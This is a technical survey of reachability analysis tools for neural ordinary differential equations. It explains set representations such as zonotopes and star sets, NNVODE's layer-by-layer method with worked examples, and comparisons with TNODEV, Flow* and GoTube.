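# Reachability tools and benchmarks for neural ODEs, from NNVODE to TNODEV

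## Neural ODEs, reachable sets and the shapes used to enclose them

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network whose internal state changes continuously over time. A conventional network sends its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer multiplies by a matrix, adds a vector and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. In a neural ODE the same kind of stack supplies a velocity. For every state x, the network f gives the rate at which x changes:

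$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x), \qquad x(0) = u.$$

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers and u is the input. A numerical solver computes x from time 0 to a final time $t_f$. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) date neural ODEs to 2018 in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. In *TNODEV*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) also cite a chemical-engineering paper from 1992.

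Engineers have begun to use neural ODEs in controllers for physical systems and in classifiers that feed automated decisions. A batch of successful test runs is weak evidence that these systems are safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a small switching system from 5,000 random starting points and found that one of its four modes appeared in only 6 runs. They also report realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Reachability analysis, one such method, takes a whole set of inputs at once and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from them.

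NNVODE and TNODEV are two tools built for this purpose between 2022 and 2026. NNVODE, from Vanderbilt University, extended the existing neural-network verifier NNV to networks that contain differential equations. TNODEV, which a group at Université Gustave Eiffel released in June 2026, computes sets with a less precise method that takes less computation, and repeats it on smaller pieces of the input.

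### A layer, or a model of something that moves

People use the equation above in two ways, and the choice determines what a reachability tool has to compute.

In the first, the neural ODE replaces several similar layers of a larger network, as in an image classifier with a differential equation in the middle. The designer fixes $t_f$ before training, typically at 1, and the rest of the network receives only the final state $x(t_f)$, not the states before it.

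In the second, the neural ODE models a time series or a physical system, and $t$ is real time. The user picks $t_f$, and the whole interval $[0, t_f]$ matters, because a car that keeps a safe distance at the fifth second but not at the third has still failed.

Both uses require f to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the difference between its values at two points never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance between those points. Each input then has exactly one trajectory. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid satisfy this condition.

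Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cover both uses with one definition. A *general neural ODE*, or GNODE, is a sequence of N layers. At least one is an ODE block (a neural ODE used as a layer), and any others are discrete layers, such as fully connected, convolutional or ReLU layers. With N = 1, the GNODE is a plain neural ODE. The definition also covers a feedback loop between a neural controller and a neural ODE that models the controlled machine, because unrolling the loop for a fixed number of control steps gives a sequence that alternates between discrete layers and ODE blocks.

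### Reachable sets, and what an enclosure can prove

Write $\Phi(t, u)$ for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at u. For an input set $X_{in}$, the reachable set at the final time is

$$R(X_{in}) = \{\, \Phi(t_f, u) : u \in X_{in} \,\}.$$

For a system over time, we want the union of these sets over all t between 0 and $t_f$, which Sayed and colleagues call the reachable tube. Tools usually cover the tube in short time steps of length δ, enclosing every state the system can reach during [0, δ], then during [δ, 2δ], and so on. The resulting sequence of sets is a *flowpipe*. For a GNODE, the computation runs layer by layer, and the reachable set of one layer becomes the input set of the next.

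No algorithm can compute these sets exactly in every case because, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan recall, reachability is undecidable for nonlinear dynamical systems. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set Ω that contains R and may be larger. A method is *sound* if Ω always contains the true output for every input in $X_{in}$, and *complete* if every point of Ω is the output of some such input. NNVODE's results are sound but incomplete. GoTube, a statistical tool, is not sound in this sense, because its sets contain all trajectories only with a confidence level chosen by the user.

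Soundness is enough to prove safety. Suppose U is a region the system must never enter. If Ω does not intersect U, then R, which lies inside Ω, does not intersect U either, so the system is safe. This holds however many unreachable states Ω includes.

If Ω overlaps U, the system may or may not reach U, because the overlap may consist entirely of points that the system never visits. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example with two versions of an insulin-infusion algorithm for diabetic patients. For one version, the flowpipe proved that blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the analysis could not establish the bound, so it is unknown whether a patient's glucose would ever exceed it.

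A tool can prove a violation by finding a witness, an input whose trajectory ends up in U. TNODEV looks for one by simulating sample inputs before it computes any sets, and it returns "unknown" if it finds neither a witness nor a proof of safety within its budget. Another way to prove a violation is to compute an *inner-approximation*, a set that lies wholly within the reachable set. If it contains an unsafe point, some trajectory must reach that point. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) develops this approach for differential equations.

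### The shapes

A program cannot store an arbitrary set, so each tool uses a family of shapes that a short list of numbers can describe. The families differ mainly in how they handle two operations.

The first operation is the affine map $x \mapsto Mx + b$. A fully connected layer without its activation is an affine map. A linear ODE $dx/dt = Ax + b$ also gives one, because its solution at time $t_f$ is $Mx(0) + c$, where $M$ is the matrix exponential of $A t_f$ and $c$ is a fixed vector. The second operation is intersection with a half-space $\{x : a^\top x \le e\}$, which keeps the part of the set on one side of a flat cut. The ReLU function $\max(0, z)$ keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so an exact treatment has to divide the set at $z = 0$.

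**Boxes.** A box gives each coordinate its own interval:

$$B = \{\, x : l_i \le x_i \le u_i \ \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}.$$

In two dimensions, a box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Storing a box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers, but an affine map usually turns a box into a tilted parallelogram, which the program must then enclose in a new box. Sayed and colleagues prove a formula for the tightest one. In terms of half-widths, it amounts to $r' = |M|\,r$, where r lists the old half-widths and |M| is the map's matrix M with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A sloping cut takes off a corner, so cutting a box with a half-space leaves a box only if the cut is parallel to a face.

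**Zonotopes.** A zonotope has a centre c and generator vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i : \alpha_i \in [-1, 1] \,\Big\}.$$

Sliding a point back and forth along a zonotope's first generator traces a line segment, sliding that segment along the second gives a parallelogram, and sliding the parallelogram along a third gives a hexagon whose opposite sides are parallel. A box is the special case with one generator along each axis. Affine maps are exact and easy to compute, since the program multiplies the centre and every generator by M and adds b to the centre. Adding an error term to the set is also exact, but every addition brings new generators, and *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) identifies this growth as the critical bottleneck when an algorithm repeats the operation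 many times. Zonotopes handle half-space cuts poorly because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and cutting off one side generally destroys that symmetry.

**Star sets.** A star set keeps the centre and the vectors but lets linear inequalities restrict the coefficients:

$$S = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{q} \alpha_i v_i : C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

The picture is a zonotope after someone has trimmed it with straight cuts, leaving a lopsided polygon. An affine map changes c and the $v_i$ and leaves the inequalities alone. Intersecting with the half-space $a^\top x \le e$ adds one row to them, namely $(a^\top V)\alpha \le e - a^\top c$, where V has the vectors $v_i$ as its columns. Both operations are exact, which is why star sets suit ReLU layers. The price comes when the program needs plain numbers out of the set, because finding the tightest range of a coordinate means solving linear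 programs. (In the wider literature, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define it, the condition on α can be anything at all. The set may then be non-convex, and closed formulas for many operations disappear.)

**Polynomial zonotopes.** All reachable sets of a linear ODE that starts from a convex set are convex. Nonlinear dynamics bend them, and a convex shape must then cover the hollow side of the bend as well. A polynomial zonotope allows products of the coefficients. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give an example in the plane. Written out one coordinate at a time, its points are

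$$x_1 = 4 + 2\alpha_1 + (1 + 2\alpha_1^3)\,\alpha_2 + \beta_1, \qquad x_2 = 4 + 2\,(1 + \alpha_1^3)\,\alpha_2,$$

where each of the three coefficients ranges over [-1, 1].

Without the $\beta_1$ term, fixing $\alpha_1$ and varying $\alpha_2$ traces a line segment. At $\alpha_1 = -1$ the segment is horizontal and has length 2. At $\alpha_1 = 1$ it runs from (3, 0) to (9, 8) and has length 10. In an ordinary zonotope, changing $\alpha_1$ could only shift the segment. Here it also rotates and stretches the segment, which gives the set curved edges. The $\beta_1$ term then extends the set horizontally by 1 in each direction. Affine maps of these sets are still exact, but the family is not closed under intersection with half-spaces.

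**Taylor models.** A Taylor model encloses a function, and the set comes from evaluating it. It pairs a polynomial p with an interval I such that

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for all } x \in D,$$

where D is the domain. The graph is a curved ribbon with p running along the middle and I fixing the thickness. For tanh on [-0.5, 0.5], the polynomial $x - x^3/3$ with I = [-0.004, 0.004] is a valid Taylor model, since the largest error, at the two ends, is about 0.0038. In reachability analysis the polynomial describes the state as a function of the initial state and time, so the enclosure keeps track of which outputs belong to which inputs. An affine map acts exactly on the polynomial, but the remainder I is a box and suffers like any other box. Cuts are again hard. Flow\*, a tool that uses Taylor models, has to over-approximate the intersections.

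| Shape | Affine map | Cut by a half-space |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Usually needs a new, larger box | Exact only for cuts parallel to a face |
| Zonotope | Exact | Over-approximation |
| Star set with linear constraints | Exact | Exact |
| Polynomial zonotope | Exact | Over-approximation |
| Taylor model | Exact except for the remainder interval | Over-approximation |

### A rotating square

The cost of a poor fit compounds over time, and a two-dimensional linear system is enough to show it. Take

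$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} -0.1 & 2 \\ -2 & -0.1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The entries of 2 and -2 turn the plane at 2 radians per unit of time, and the entries of -0.1 shrink it slowly. If the initial set is an upright square of half-width 0.2, then by t = π it has made one full turn and shrunk by a factor of $e^{-0.1\pi} \approx 0.73$, so the exact reachable set is again an upright square, with half-width about 0.146.

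Now suppose a program can store only upright boxes and covers the same period in eight steps. Each step turns the square by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 4 per cent. After the first step the true set stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width 0.272. No trajectory has entered the four corner regions of that box, but the program carries them forward with the rest of it. The second step tilts the enlarged box, and the program encloses the result in another upright box, with half-width 0.370. The true set has by then turned through 90 degrees and is upright again, with half-width 0.185, half that of the box.

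So the excess doubles every two steps. After eight steps the computed half-width is about 2.34, 16 times the true one. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and it comes from replacing each set with a simpler, larger one.

Shorter steps widen the enclosure here, although they usually reduce numerical error. Sixteen steps give a half-width of about 10.5, and the half-width approaches 78 as the steps get shorter. A single step covering the full turn would give the exact answer, but this works only because the system is linear and has an exact solution formula.

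A zonotope avoids the problem in this example. Its two generators start as (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and after eight matrix multiplications they are (0.146, 0) and (0, 0.146), with nothing added. In a nonlinear system, each step also contributes an error term and hence new generators, so the program periodically encloses the zonotope in one with fewer generators. Althoff and colleagues point out that this reduction brings back the wrapping effect, and that taking more time steps then generally stops reducing the error.

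The example also shows how a loose enclosure can fail to prove a true property. Suppose the specification requires each coordinate to finish within 1 of where the centre of the square finishes. The exact set meets this requirement, reaching only 0.146 from that point, but the box computation reaches 2.34 and so can't prove it. *Input splitting* can fix this by dividing the initial square into 16 equal cells and running the same eight box steps on each. The union of the results reaches only about 0.69 from that point, which proves the property but takes 16 times the computation.

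### Runtime and tightness

Comparisons between the tools use these two quantities. Runtime is the wall-clock time of a reachability computation on a stated machine. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues stopped each computation after two hours, so some of their entries are timeouts, which give only a lower bound on runtime. Sayed and colleagues timed one reachability call, without splitting, for their comparison of set methods.

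Tightness is how little Ω exceeds the true reachable set. Since the true set is normally unknown, published comparisons can only say which of two sound enclosures is smaller. The 2022 paper did this mostly by plotting the sets on top of each other. Sayed and colleagues put a number on it, the *geometric mean width*:

$$\mu(\Omega) = \sqrt[n]{\mathrm{Vol}(\Omega)}.$$

μ is the side length of an n-dimensional cube with the same volume as Ω. For a box, it is the geometric mean of the widths, $\big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - l_i)\big)^{1/n}$. Taking the n-th root gives μ the units of a single coordinate, so two-dimensional and five-dimensional results are roughly comparable. In the rotating example, the exact set at t = π has μ = 0.29 and the repeatedly boxed set has μ = 4.67.

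The measure can mislead in two ways. First, a box 100 wide and 0.01 high has μ = 1, the same as a unit square, although it would fail almost any specification on its first coordinate. Second, for star sets Sayed and colleagues use the volume of the surrounding box, because the exact volume of a polytope takes too much computation in higher dimensions. For a square standing on its corner, this makes μ about 41 per cent too large.

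## How NNVODE combines star sets and zonotopes

NNV (Neural Network Verification) is a MATLAB toolbox first released in 2020. That version propagated star sets through feedforward and convolutional networks, either exactly or with an over-approximation. It also analysed feedback loops in which a neural network controls a machine governed by a differential equation. When that equation was nonlinear, NNV used CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that computes reachable sets with zonotopes.

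The differential equation stayed outside the network, though. A user could describe a controller and a machine, but could not put an ODE block between two convolutional layers. When Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared tools in 2022, they judged that NNV might handle a plain neural ODE after minor changes but could not handle a general one. Their extension, NNVODE, makes the ODE block a layer like any other. Most of the mathematics already existed: star propagation in NNV, zonotopes in CORA, and a star method for linear differential equations that Bak and Duggirala had published in 2017. NNVODE added the framework that passes one set through all three, in whatever order the network requires.

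### The loop over layers

NNVODE takes an input set $R_0$ and a network whose N layers compute the functions $f_1, \dots, f_N$. It goes through the layers in order and computes, for each one, a set $R_i$ with

$$R_i \supseteq \{\, f_i(y) : y \in R_{i-1} \,\}.$$

If layer $i$ is an ODE block, the program reads the block's integration time (a final time or an interval) and calls a method for differential equations. For any other layer, it calls a star-set method. The last set, $R_N$, is the result.

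Soundness carries over from layer to layer. If $R_{i-1}$ contains every value that can enter layer $i$, and the method for layer $i$ misses no possible output, then $R_i$ contains every value that can leave the layer. Looseness also carries over, because $R_i$ contains the image of every unreachable point in $R_{i-1}$.

The 2022 version supports these layers:

| Layer | Set | Method |
|---|---|---|
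| ODE block, linear | Star | "Direct" (matrix exponential) |
| ODE block, nonlinear | Zonotope or polynomial zonotope | CORA |
| Fully connected, linear or ReLU | Star | Exact or approximate |
| Fully connected, with tanh, sigmoid, leaky ReLU or saturating linear activation | Star | Approximate |
| 2-D convolution, batch normalisation, max pooling, average pooling | ImageStar | Exact or approximate |

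An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and basis vectors are images. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition that covers both vectors and images, in which the centre and basis vectors may be arrays of any shape and the linear inequalities on the coefficients are unchanged.

Inside an ODE block, f can use only fully connected layers with continuously differentiable activations, so a ReLU can come before or after a block but not within it. For nonlinear blocks, the user can set CORA's parameters by hand or let CORA adapt them as it runs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried the options on one benchmark and, for the rest of their paper, used zonotopes with fixed settings for nonlinear blocks, the direct method for linear blocks, and approximate stars for every discrete layer.

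### Stars through a ReLU layer

Suppose the input to a ReLU layer is a star set. Its i-th coordinate is $x_i = c_i + \sum_j \alpha_j v_{ij}$, where the coefficients satisfy $C\alpha \le d$. Let l and u be the smallest and largest values that $x_i$ can take. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and the program replaces $c_i$ and all the $v_{ij}$ with zeros. Both operations are affine maps and therefore exact. Neurons with l < 0 < u, usually called unstable, are harder to handle.

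The exact method splits the star in two at an unstable neuron. One piece gets the extra inequality $x_i \ge 0$ and keeps its i-th coordinate, while the other gets $x_i \le 0$ and has its i-th coordinate set to zero. The union of the two stars is exactly the set of possible outputs. The method may split each piece again at the next neuron, so k unstable neurons can produce up to $2^k$ stars, or about a million for k = 20.

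The approximate method keeps a single star. It introduces a new coefficient for the output $y_i$ and ties it to the input with three inequalities:

$$y_i \ge 0, \qquad y_i \ge x_i, \qquad y_i \le \frac{u\,(x_i - l)}{u - l}.$$

The graph of the ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The third inequality keeps the output on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so the three inequalities together bound the triangle between that line and the graph. The triangle has area $-lu/2$ and is tallest at $x_i = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the method allows any value up to $-lu/(u-l)$, which is 0.5 for an input range of [-1, 1].

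Each unstable neuron therefore adds one coefficient and three inequalities to the star. The inequalities still contain $x_i$, written in terms of the old coefficients, which preserves much of the method's precision. If two neurons depend on the same input, the star keeps that dependence, so it can exclude combinations of outputs that no single input would produce.

The exact method can't be used for tanh and sigmoid because they have no straight pieces to cut along. The approximate method encloses each curve between straight lines.

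Finding the tightest l and u takes two linear programs per neuron, so a wide layer requires many. *NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi et al., 2023) describes a shortcut in which NNV stores a zonotope that contains the star. NNV computes rough bounds from the zonotope using only sums of absolute values, then solves linear programs only for neurons whose rough range contains zero. It also has "relaxed" methods that skip a user-chosen share of the remaining linear programs and use the rough bounds instead.

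Their results on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, give an idea of how many proofs are lost by saving time. On 45 instances of one property, the exact method proved 42 and found violations in the other 3, with a reported time of 521.9 seconds on eight cores. The approximate star found the same 3 violations and 29 of the proofs in 0.64 seconds. Skipping a quarter of the linear programs reduced the time only to 0.62 seconds and left 8 proofs, while skipping all of them reduced it to 0.03 seconds and left none.

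Under a time limit, the exact method can prove fewer instances than the approximate one. Tumlin and colleagues ran 20 instances of the same property with a limit of 900 seconds each. The exact method proved 8 and ran out of time on 9, while the approximate star method proved 10, with an average time of 0.69 seconds. None of these networks contains an ODE block, but the same star methods are used for the discrete layers around a block.

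### Linear ODE blocks

If every activation inside an ODE block is the identity, the layers collapse into one affine function. With two layers,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Ax + b, \qquad A = W_2 W_1, \quad b = W_2 b_1 + b_2,$$

and more layers work the same way. The linear spiral model in the 2022 paper, for instance, has a hidden layer of ten neurons and two states. Its A is a 2 × 2 matrix, so the hidden neurons make no difference to the reachability problem once the program has multiplied the matrices.

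Such an equation has an explicit solution. Define the matrix exponential by its series,

$$e^{At} = I + At + \frac{(At)^2}{2!} + \frac{(At)^3}{3!} + \cdots,$$

whose derivative with respect to t is $A e^{At}$. Multiply the differential equation by $e^{-At}$ and move the term with A to the left. The left side is then the derivative of a product:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-At} x(t)\big) = e^{-At} b.$$

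Integrating from 0 to t and multiplying by $e^{At}$ gives

$$x(t) = Mx(0) + c, \qquad M = e^{At}, \qquad c = \int_0^t e^{A(t-s)}\, b \; ds.$$

When A is invertible, the integral equals $A^{-1}(e^{At} - I)\,b$. Otherwise, one can append b to A as an extra column, add a row of zeros underneath, multiply this larger matrix by t, and take the exponential. The result contains M and c as blocks.

For a fixed t, then, the whole block is an affine map. Let the incoming star have centre $c_0$ and basis vectors $v_i$. Substituting $x(0) = c_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ gives

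$$x(t) = (Mc_0 + c) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, (Mv_i), \qquad C\alpha \le d.$$

Each α that satisfies the unchanged inequalities gives one starting point and the state it reaches, so the new star contains exactly the reachable states. The block adds no error apart from rounding, however long the integration time, so any other over-approximation in the output set comes from the input set.

Because M changes with t, the program computes one star per time point. These sets are exact at t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but they do not cover the states in between, which matters to a user who cares about the whole interval $[0, t_f]$. Bak and Duggirala called their method "simulation-equivalent" reachability because its sets match what a fixed-step simulation could visit. The gaps do not affect an image classifier, but for a moving vehicle, a violation that begins and ends between two samples would go unnoticed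 unless the user chooses small steps and adds a margin for the gaps.

### Nonlinear ODE blocks

With a tanh in the block there is no explicit solution to use. CORA's method replaces the equation with a linear one for a short time, accounts for the error, and then repeats with a new linear equation. A one-dimensional neural ODE is enough to follow it through:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tanh(x), \qquad x(0) \in [0.4,\, 0.6], \qquad \text{time step } \delta = 0.1.$$

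The step begins by linearising f at a point $x^*$ near the middle of the current set:

$$f(x) = f(x^*) + A(x - x^*) + r(x).$$

Here A is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of f at $x^*$, and r(x) is the difference between f(x) and its linear part. In the example, the linear part at $x^* = 0.5$ is $-0.462 - 0.786\,(x - 0.5)$.

Next comes a bound on r. Taylor's theorem bounds each component by second derivatives:

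$$|r_i(x)| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} h_{ijk}\, |x_j - x_j^*|\, |x_k - x_k^*|,$$

where $h_{ijk}$ is the largest absolute value of $\partial^2 f_i / \partial x_j \partial x_k$ on the region that the trajectories cross during the step. (This is also why a ReLU inside the block would cause trouble, since it has no second derivative at zero.) The program doesn't know that region yet, because the region depends on r. It therefore guesses, computes the sets that follow from the guess, and checks that they stay inside it. If they don't, it enlarges the guess and tries again.

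Suppose the guess in the example is that x stays within [0.36, 0.6] for the whole step. Every point in this interval is at most 0.14 from $x^*$. The second derivative of $-\tanh$ lies between 0 and 0.77 for positive x, so r lies between 0 and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.77 \times 0.14^2 \approx 0.0076$.

The program then propagates the set by multiplying the zonotope by $e^{A\delta}$, adding the shift from the constant terms, and adding a set that covers the effect of every possible r. The linear part alone takes [0.4, 0.6] to about [0.3631, 0.5480]. The remainder can push a trajectory up by at most 0.0007, so the result is [0.3631, 0.5487]. No trajectory left [0.36, 0.6] on the way, so the guess was right. The exact solution, $\sinh x(t) = e^{-t} \sinh x(0)$, gives a true set of [0.3636, 0.5482], so the enclosure is about half a per cent too wide.

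If the program also needs a flowpipe, it covers the time within the step by enclosing the starting and final sets together and adding a margin for how much the trajectories curve between them.

The remainder bound grows with the square of the distance from $x^*$, so it is larger for wider sets. Starting the same step from [0.3, 0.7] makes the bound nearly three times as large. A nonlinear block therefore carries forward any excess width from an earlier layer and also adds to it, because the linearisation is less accurate over a wider set. Splitting the input into smaller cells reduces the linearisation error for the same reason.

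The remainder is a box in n dimensions, so adding it to a zonotope creates up to n new generators per step. The program ends each step by reducing the number of generators. A common rule keeps the generators that most affect the shape and replaces the others with a box that contains their sum. One replacement barely enlarges the set if the replaced generators are short, but the program may make hundreds of replacements, and the wrapping effect returns. After the reduction, the program chooses a new $x^*$, linearises again, and continues until it reaches $t_f$.

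NNV's *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial in the tool's documentation, gives settings for a model with five states over 10 seconds.

The time step there is 0.05, so the procedure runs for 200 rounds. A shorter step tightens the remainder because the trajectories have less time to move away from $x^*$, but it requires more rounds, more new generators and more reductions.

The Taylor order is 4. The tutorial suggests 4 to 6 and describes the setting as the order of the expansion that approximates the nonlinear dynamics. In CORA's linearisation method, it sets how many terms of the series for $e^{A\delta}$ CORA computes before bounding the rest. A separate setting, the tensor order, controls the expansion of f itself. Its value of 2 corresponds to the procedure above, which uses a linear part and a bound from second derivatives. With short steps, the Taylor order is seldom the main source of error. If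 Aδ is about 0.1, the first term left out at order 4 is about $10^{-7}$, whereas the remainder in the one-dimensional example contributed 0.0007.

The zonotope order limits the number of generators. By the usual definition, which CORA follows, it is the number of generators divided by the dimension, although the tutorial calls it the maximum number of generators. The tutorial's value of 20 thus allows 100 generators in five dimensions. A box with five generators that gains five per step reaches that limit after 19 steps, so most of the 200 steps end with a reduction. A higher order postpones the loss of precision from reduction but makes every operation on the set slower.

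### Where the two shapes meet

Discrete layers produce star sets, but CORA's method for nonlinear ODE blocks needs a zonotope. In a network of the form "discrete, ODE, discrete, ODE, discrete" with nonlinear ODE blocks, NNVODE therefore has to convert between the two set representations four times.

Coming out of a block, the change costs nothing, since a zonotope is already a star whose inequalities are $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$. (If the user has chosen polynomial zonotopes, a star with linear inequalities can't follow their curved edges, so that conversion does lose something.)

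Converting a star set to a zonotope usually enlarges it, because a zonotope is symmetric, and one that contains an asymmetric star also contains points outside it. The amount of enlargement depends on the rule for choosing the zonotope. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention set conversion between layers but don't give the rule, and they refer readers to an earlier NNV paper and the tool's manual for a complete description of the methods. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists the sets for neural ODEs only as "Star + Zono (via CORA)". The tutorial's example avoids the enlargement because its network has no discrete layers and its input set is a star that describes a box, which a zonotope can represent exactly.

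The simplest rule would be to find the range of each coordinate with linear programs and pass on the resulting box. This gives the tightest range for each coordinate but discards all relations between coordinates. Another candidate is the kind of zonotope NNV already uses for quick bounds. Its slanted generators preserve some of those relations. A small network illustrates how much the choice can matter.

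### A network that halves its input

Suppose an input x in [-1, 1] feeds two neurons, which compute $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. An ODE block with $dy/dt = -y$ then runs for time ln 2, which halves both values because $e^{-\ln 2} = 1/2$. The specification requires $y_1 + y_2$ to be at most 0.75 at the end for every input.

The property holds because, before the block, one of the two values is always zero and the other is |x|. Their sum is therefore at most 1, and the block reduces it to at most 0.5.

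The approximate star can prove this. Both neurons have the input range [-1, 1], so their upper inequalities are

$$y_1 \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad y_2 \le \frac{-x + 1}{2}.$$

Adding them cancels x and leaves $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. In the plane, the true outputs form two line segments, from the origin to (1, 0) and from the origin to (0, 1), and the star is the triangle with vertices at those three points. The ODE block is linear, so NNVODE applies $M = \tfrac{1}{2} I$ to the star and keeps the inequalities. The resulting triangle has sides half as long, so the sum of its coordinates is at most 0.5.

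If the set is enclosed in a box before it enters the block, each value ranges over [0, 1], so the box includes the point (1, 1), which would require x to be 1 and -1 at once. The block sends that point to (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1. This exceeds the limit of 0.75, so the limit can't be proved and the answer is "unknown". The block introduces no error in either case. Using an exact star for the ReLU layer would not help, because the smallest box around the two true segments is the same square.

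A slanted zonotope does better than the box. On [-1, 1], ReLU(x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so the set

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{4}\beta_1, \qquad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{4}\beta_2, \qquad x, \beta_1, \beta_2 \in [-1, 1]$$

contains all the true outputs. In the sum, x cancels again, and $y_1 + y_2$ is at most 1. This zonotope is larger than the box, with an area of 1.25 against 1, and it even includes negative values, which no ReLU produces. A comparison by geometric mean width would rank it behind the box, yet it proves the property and the box doesn't.

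With a linear block, NNVODE avoids this choice altogether. With $dy/dt = -\tanh(y)$ in each coordinate it can't, because CORA needs a zonotope. The exact solution from the earlier example gives the largest possible sum for each starting set, on the generous assumption that CORA adds no error of its own:

| Set entering the block | Area | Largest sum, $dy/dt = -y$ | Largest sum, $dy/dt = -\tanh(y)$ |
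|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate star (triangle) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Box | 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Slanted zonotope | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The proof would succeed even if CORA, starting from the slanted zonotope, overestimated the sum by nearly 0.2. If CORA started from the box instead, no choice of time step, Taylor order or zonotope order would make the proof succeed, so the user would have to split the input first. Splitting at x = 0 is enough, because each half then has only one active neuron and the box around its outputs is a single line segment.

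### From NNVODE to NNV3

In 2023, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues merged NNVODE into NNV 2.0. The new version replaced the separate classes for feedforward and convolutional networks with a single class that also covers neural ODEs, recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. It reads networks in the common ONNX format and specifications in VNN-LIB, the format that verification competitions use. NNV 2.0 kept the 2022 methods for ODE blocks and still relies on CORA for nonlinear ones. The 2023 paper includes reruns of three of the earlier applications: a dynamical system with a fixed point, digit classifiers and adaptive cruise control.

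NNV3 followed in 2026, and most of its additions concern networks other than neural ODEs. It extends star sets to video, graphs and uncertain weights, and it can check fairness properties. The project's version history lists neural ODEs under 2.0 and no additions for them under 3.0. Tumlin and colleagues report no experiment with an ODE block.

For neural ODEs, users therefore get mainly the 2022 method in a better-documented package. They write the right-hand side of the equation as a MATLAB function, wrap it in an object for linear or nonlinear equations, and place that object in a network as a layer. The tutorial describes three methods. "Direct" computes the matrix exponential, and "krylov" approximates the same calculation for linear systems with many states. The third, "ode45", is for nonlinear equations, and according to the tutorial it runs CORA and returns a sound over-approximation.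 Its name is confusing because MATLAB's ordinary solver is also called ode45 and gives no guaranteed error bounds.

NNV3's probabilistic mode could extend this in principle. It samples inputs, runs the network, trains a simpler model to imitate it, and uses a further batch of calibration samples to measure how far the imitation can be off. Because the mode only has to run the network, the computation it needs does not depend on how hard the layers are to enclose, and Tumlin and colleagues describe it as independent of the architecture. Their example with an object detector used 9,230 calibration samples per property. It guaranteed, with at least 99.9 per cent confidence, that the output for a new input from the same distribution would fall in the computed set with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. The set may still miss some outputs, so a "safe" verdict in this mode is weaker than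 one from NNVODE's original method.

Few other tools are described as supporting neural ODEs. NNV's comparison table covers 13 other verifiers and lists only StarV as supporting them. The table is a poor guide to the field, though, because it omits TNODEV, GoTube and JuliaReach, and marks CORA as lacking support even though NNV relies on CORA for every nonlinear block.

The Vanderbilt group has also begun a Python successor to NNV, called n2v, which entered the annual verification competition for the first time in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the teams' own descriptions of their tools. NNV's description includes neural ODEs, but n2v's mentions only star sets, zonotopes and boxes, with no differential equations. For now, anyone who wants to verify an ODE block with these tools will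 probably need NNV and a MATLAB licence.

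## How the competing tools compute their bounds

NNVODE carries a zonotope through a nonlinear ODE block in short time steps. Flow\* and JuliaReach use polynomials instead, GoTube simulates random samples, and TNODEV computes only the lower and upper limits of a box.

### Taylor models and sampled tubes

Flow\* encloses the state during each time step in a Taylor model. To find the model's polynomial, it can start from the guess $x(t) = x(0)$ and repeatedly substitute the latest guess into the right-hand side of

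$$x(t) = x(0) + \int_0^t f(x(s))\,ds.$$

Each round gets one more power of t right. Flow\* then picks a trial error interval and puts it through the formula together with the polynomial. If the result fits inside the polynomial plus the trial interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the exact solution does too. Otherwise, Flow\* needs a larger interval or a shorter step. The resulting flowpipe is sound, but Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, list Flow\* among the tools that suffer from the wrapping effect. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also point out that Flow\* needs a separate formula for each state's derivative, whereas NNVODE accepts matrix products.

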